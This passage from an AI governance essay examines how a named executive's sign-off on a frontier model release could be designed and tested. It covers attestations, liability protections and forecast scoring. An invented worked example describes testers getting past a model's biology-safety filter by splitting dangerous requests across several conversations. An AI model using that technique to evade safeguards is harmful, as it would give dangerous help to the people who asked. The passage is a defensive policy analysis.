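| California privacy regulations | Responsible executive | That assessments took place | By 1 April, starting in 2028, to the privacy agency | Perjury |

No frontier developer has yet released a model under a law that required an executive to sign for its risk, so any ranking of these demands rests on argument. Naming a contact should have almost no effect on a release decision, because the contact doesn't make it. Allocating roles could have a larger effect if it gives someone whose job is to find problems a part in the decision. But an executive with ongoing responsibility for a risk may never have to make up her mind about it by a set date.

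Signing a statement of facts gives a person a reason to check them. A signed statement is most useful when the facts are specific, such as which tests the staff ran, how much time outside experts had, and which results were still missing at the time of signing.

Statements about procedure are the most likely to become a formality. An officer who must certify that her company followed a long protocol can just collect confirmations from colleagues, as chief executives collect sub-certificates before certifying their company's accounts.

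A risk judgment is the hardest of the three for an officer to sign and for a court to test. It is also the only one that requires her to consider whether the company should release the model. It should work best when she signs before the release and expects questions from people who understand the tests. The experiments on accountability support both conditions, but SB 1047 met them only partly. Her statement could arrive after the release, and it went to the Attorney General's office, which employs mostly lawyers. They might be better at checking whether she had told the truth than whether her testers had tried hard enough.

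### The defence of ignorance

A required signature can help a regulator investigate after an incident, even if it didn't improve anyone's thinking before the release. Suppose criminals use a model to attack a power grid, and investigators discover that a tester reported the weakness two months before the release. The chief executive says the safety team never told him, the safety team says it assumed he had read the report, and both may be telling the truth. If the law had required one officer to state that she had reviewed the test results, investigators would know whom to question, and she could not easily claim that she didn't know about the weakness.

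An attestation's wording affects how far the person who signs it can later plead that she did not know it was false. An officer who signs that a statement is true "to my knowledge" keeps most of that defence, which helps to explain how a chief executive could be acquitted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by arguing that subordinates had deceived him. The final version of SB 1047 would have limited the defence further by requiring the officer to describe the materials she had reviewed. An officer is much less likely to be honestly mistaken about what she reviewed than about what a model can do.

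If listing a document makes an officer answerable for its contents, she also has a reason to review fewer documents. She might read a two-page summary, list it truthfully and leave the 300 pages of test results to others. American courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it, but prosecutors must show that she already suspected it, and an officer who never asks awkward questions may not have suspected anything.

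SB 53 deals with part of this problem without requiring a signature. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can report a danger anonymously inside the company, and the company must normally share these reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It need not show a report to an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. An executive who receives a report can't later claim that nobody told her about the danger, even if she chose not to read it. But a warning filed in January may not reach the directors until the end of March, and the company may have released the model by then.

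## How could a sign-off be designed to improve decisions, and how could it be tested?

A sign-off is most likely to improve a release decision if the signer knows before the evidence arrives that she will have to explain her decision, answers her critics in writing before she decides, and is unlikely to be punished for a careful decision that turns out badly. No developer is known to have tested a sign-off with all these features. A developer could do so by asking its staff to judge risk files for which it already knows the correct answers.

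### A record made before the decision

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI developers write a record of every consequential decision before acting on it. The record would name the people who supplied the evidence, the people who challenged the decision and the person who made it. It would state whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and the company would later add what happened. Critics' pay and promotion would not be allowed to depend on the decision going ahead. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that names the person who made the decision but not the critics, so that a junior employee could object safely.

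After a serious failure, a public review would assess how the decision was made rather than its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the company had disclosed the evidence and stated the uncertainty, whether someone had answered the warnings in writing, and whether managers had refrained from retaliating against critics. A signer whose decision met these standards would have a defence even if the release went badly.

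Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two ways a half-finished sign-off system fails. A company may keep good records that never lead to a correction or a penalty, in which case "the name is decoration". Or it may log a challenge after the decision, too late to affect it. They therefore want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge.

They support the proposal with theory and precedent but offer no test of it. They list fifty older mechanisms, from the Roman veto to the engineer's stamp, as illustrations, not as evidence that such arrangements would transfer to AI. They also accept that none of the theories they cite establishes that their measures will work. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

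Naming an owner would itself be a change for most developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Microsoft's framework explicitly designated risk owners.

A bad outcome is one trigger for the proposed review, so the reviewers will often know how the release turned out. Grading each file before the launch would protect them from outcome bias.

### Eight parts and their side effects

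The table adds to this proposal the findings from experiments and past cases. Nobody has tested the eight parts together, and each could backfire.

| Part of the design | Finding behind it | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name the signer before testing starts | Early notice corrected first impressions, and late notice did not | The launch team knows whom to lobby |
| Collect private probability estimates before any discussion | People move towards the known views of those they answer to | Writing down a number can commit her to it |
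| Choose reviewers whose views she doesn't know | People facing such an audience criticised their own reasoning | She prepares for every possible question, which takes time |
| Require written answers to dissent | OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update although some testers felt uneasy | Staff object to protect themselves, and she sends stock replies |
| Score forecasts that somebody can check | Forecasters judged on accuracy pulled ahead over ten months | She neglects dangers that are hard to count |
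| Protect reasoned decisions that turn out badly | People judge a decision more harshly after a bad result | A careless signer with good paperwork escapes too |
| Penalise concealment | Investigators can check facts more easily than sincere forecasts | People write less down or avoid finding out |
| Have different people sign the risk judgment and the release | People playing managers kept a dangerous drug on sale | Each signer relies on the other to say no |

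The private estimates need the most care, because people who commit to a position early tend to defend it. Before the discussion, the signer should therefore write down the reasons for and against, then her estimate, and give the estimate to someone who won't take part. If the company scores only her final estimate, she isn't penalized for changing her mind. Reviewers can also compare the two estimates to see how far the discussion moved her.

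The company could keep the signer from knowing the reviewers' views by choosing three reviewers at random from a dozen outside experts after she signs. She would learn the group's habits within a few releases, so the company would have to replace some of the experts every year.

How reviewers word their questions also matters. Patil and colleagues point out that a few words can turn a polite request into a demand, or a prosecutorial "justify/defend your views" into a curious "help us to understand why you see things as you do". Researchers have yet to study these effects fully, but a signer will probably volunteer a test's weaknesses more readily to a reviewer who seems curious.

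None of this ensures that the signer understands what she is signing, especially if AI wrote much of the file. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement. The signer would have to show that she can explain the safety argument in her own words, trace it back to the evidence, predict how it would be affected if some of that evidence weakened, find flaws in it, and say how it would have to change.

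She would also list what she doesn't understand and state whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she would have to learn it, explain why she can trust the specialist who understands it, or treat her lack of understanding as a reason not to decide. One suggested check is to give her a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. Barrett and colleagues have designed such checks but not yet tried them. A signer might also learn to write a convincing statement without understanding more than before.

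Penalties for concealment should apply to hidden facts, such as a deleted test result or an omitted objection. A signer can also avoid bad news by never asking for it, so the company should set the list of required tests in advance and make her explain any she skips.

The sign-off could be split between two people. One states the estimated risk, and the other decides whether the benefits justify it but cannot change the estimate. This helps only if each signer has the authority to stop the release.

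### Protecting a careful decision

Aviation regulators give up some punishment in exchange for information. Since 1975, American pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes anything that might identify the people involved and bars its analysts from having a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

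Under the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA does not use reports submitted under the program to punish people, unless the reports concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still find the reporter at fault, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if four conditions are met.

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
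- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

An AI developer could offer similar terms to an engineer who discovers that she ran a safety test with the wrong settings. Those terms would do little for a signer, because she approves a release deliberately. The protection also excludes accidents, when a signer would need it most.

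Reports prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB, which investigates such accidents, says in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. The Washington Examiner, in *NTSB*, reports testimony that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

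The business judgment rule in company law is a closer precedent for deliberate decisions. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts there will not second-guess a decision by a company's directors, even one that turns out to be unwise, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. Directors must read what is material, and read it critically, but they don't have to read everything. Courts normally find a lack of care only when directors have departed drastically from what a careful person would do.

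Delaware has a related rule for public benefit corporations, the legal form that Anthropic uses. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* protects a decision about that balance if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

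A court first applied this protection in July 2026, in a dispute over a financing deal that could raise two investors' stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report that the court dismissed the shareholders' claims, and conclude that informed, disinterested boards should have significant protection (*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

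That protection has gaps for a signer. The statute mentions directors but not officers. *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation* (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022) explains that since August 2022 companies have also been able to limit certain officers' liability for a lack of care, but this may not help a mid-level safety lead. These rules deal with lawsuits, whereas the German managers who made defensive decisions worried more about conflict with colleagues and superiors. Under the statute, owning shares also does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which is a lenient rule for someone deciding whether to launch a product that could raise the share price.

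A developer could fill these gaps by promising in the signer's contract that she will not lose pay or her position over an informed decision with recorded reasons, however the release turns out. The promise would not apply if she concealed something or grossly neglected the file.

### One release from start to finish

This example release and its numbers are invented. On 1 March, before testing starts, a developer names its head of biological safety as the risk signer and its chief executive as the release signer. One important question is whether, within 30 days of launch, outsiders will publish a method that gets past the model's biology filter at least half the time. The board decides that the chance of this must be below 10 per cent. A colleague chooses 29 other questions for the risk signer to forecast.

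By 20 April, testers have sent the model 5,000 dangerous requests, and the filter has stopped 4,960 of them. According to an appendix, one tester spread a request over several conversations and succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts.

On 22 April the risk signer, that tester and another colleague each read the file alone, write down their reasons and seal their estimates of the chance of a reliable bypass. The signer's estimate is 5 per cent, the colleague's is 8 and the tester's is 45. The signer now has to ask why the tester's number is nine times hers. In an ordinary meeting he might have said only that the filter felt a little weak. He files a written objection, and she orders three more days of attacks using his method. The testers get through in 18 of 30 attempts. The bypass is already reliable, so she raises her estimate to 70 per cent.

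Engineers add a monitor that looks for requests spread over several conversations, and the testers' success rate falls to 2 in 60. The risk signer lowers her estimate to 7 per cent. She admits in her statement that she can't judge the monitor's statistical method. Because her decision depends on that method, she has a second specialist check it before she signs on 7 May.

The chief executive can't change the 7 per cent. He weighs it against the model's benefits, approves a launch on 14 May, and commits the company to restricting the model within a day if a reliable bypass appears. Before the launch, the company picks three reviewers at random. They give the file 4 out of 5 for its use of evidence and 5 out of 5 for its answer to the objection.

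On 2 June a hobbyist publishes a reliable bypass that uses a different trick, and the company restricts the model the same day. The risk signer's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.93² + 0.93² = 1.73, close to the worst possible score of 2. But her other 29 forecasts averaged 0.20, so her average over all 30 is only 0.25. Events with a 7 per cent chance happen about one time in 14, so this miss alone is weak evidence about her judgment. The board consults the grades from before the launch and does not change her pay. If she had deleted the appendix before signing, she would have lost this protection even if nobody had ever got past the filter.

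The company launched about three weeks after the sealed estimates. Waiting that long is a disadvantage if a rival is about to launch, and for many models the extra steps would reveal nothing.

### Why disasters can't be the measure

The most direct test of this design would compare how often releases lead to disaster with and without it. Suppose it halves the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent per release to 0.5 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of decisions that each group needs:

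n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two disaster rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, n is 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 decisions per group.

If the whole industry made 50 major releases a year and half of them used the design, the study would take almost 190 years, and about 70 disasters would happen during that time.

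### An exercise with known answers

A developer could learn much more from an exercise in which staff judge risk files with known answers. Some files could describe old models that evaluators have since retested with better tools. The organisers would have to disguise these because staff might recognise them. Other files could be synthetic, with a planted flaw such as a summary that contradicts an appendix. For example, each participant could judge 20 short files, ten of which contain a flaw.

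The organisers would randomly vary three things.

- **Timing.** Half of the participants learn before opening the files that they will have to explain their judgments. The others learn this only after reading all the files and noting a first opinion on each. The files must come in a single batch, because anyone who has been surprised once will expect questions the next time.
- **Basis of review.** Half expect reviewers to judge their reasoning, and half expect a score for accuracy.
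- **Naming.** Half put their names on their judgments, and half use a number that the reviewers can't trace.

A further group should answer to nobody, and the organisers should assign people to it at random too, which Chang and colleagues did not do in their forecasting tournament. They should request explanations from everyone in the same tone, since a friendlier request to one group could produce a difference unrelated to timing or naming.

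*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) recommends assessing the quality of outcomes and of justifications separately before studying how they are related. The exercise could do this with four measures. Brier scores would measure calibration and accuracy together, and a plot of stated probabilities against actual frequencies would show calibration alone. The number of planted flaws people find, and how far they change their estimates afterwards, would show how they use contrary evidence.

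The organisers could have the justifications rated as in the tournament, where an average of about 11 trained raters read each explanation without seeing the forecaster's name or probability.

The fourth measure separates better judgment from greater caution. It comes from signal detection theory:

sensitivity = z(share of dangerous files refused) − z(share of safe files refused)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the earlier example of danger scores, the even-handed signer refuses 69 per cent of the harmful models and 31 per cent of the beneficial ones, so she scores 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. The more cautious signer with the same evidence also scores 1, and the one with better evidence scores 2.

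This exercise needs far fewer people than a study of disasters. Suppose early notice raises the share of planted flaws that people find from 50 to 65 per cent. The same formula gives about 167 judgments per group. However, judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person makes ten judgments and the correlation between them is 0.1, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 317 judgments, or 32 people, per group.

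An experiment could test timing, basis of review and naming at once with the same 64 people, because each person belongs to one half of every comparison. The group that answers to nobody would require additional people. Testing whether the three features strengthen or weaken one another would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

The organisers should test the reviewers too. They could give different reviewers the same file with different outcomes, as *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* did with its medical cases. If reviewers give lower grades when the release ended badly, the promise to protect careful decisions is unreliable.

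People could still dispute the results of one exercise. Chang and colleagues had only one chance to design each kind of accountability, and they acknowledge that supporters of the kind that does worse can always object that the version tested was unfairly weak. The developer should therefore publish its materials and planned analysis before the exercise starts, and let outsiders try other versions.

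### Trying it on real releases

Participants in an exercise don't have an impatient chief executive waiting for their answer. To test whether the design works under that pressure, a developer could introduce it gradually across its product teams. A developer with 12 teams, for example, could choose three at random to adopt the design each quarter. In any quarter before the last, it could compare teams that have adopted the design with teams that have not. A scandal elsewhere that makes everyone more cautious should affect both groups, so it is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the design.

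The developer could record forecast scores, near misses, days of delay, and how often a written objection changed a test, a safeguard or a launch date. It should also retest some of the models that signers refused or restricted, because needless refusals would otherwise look like successes.

Twelve teams are a small sample, and a safety specialist who works with several of them may carry habits from one to another. Most of the teams' decisions would concern updates and new features, not new frontier models. Several developers could pool their results to get a larger sample, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a release, a near miss and an objection.
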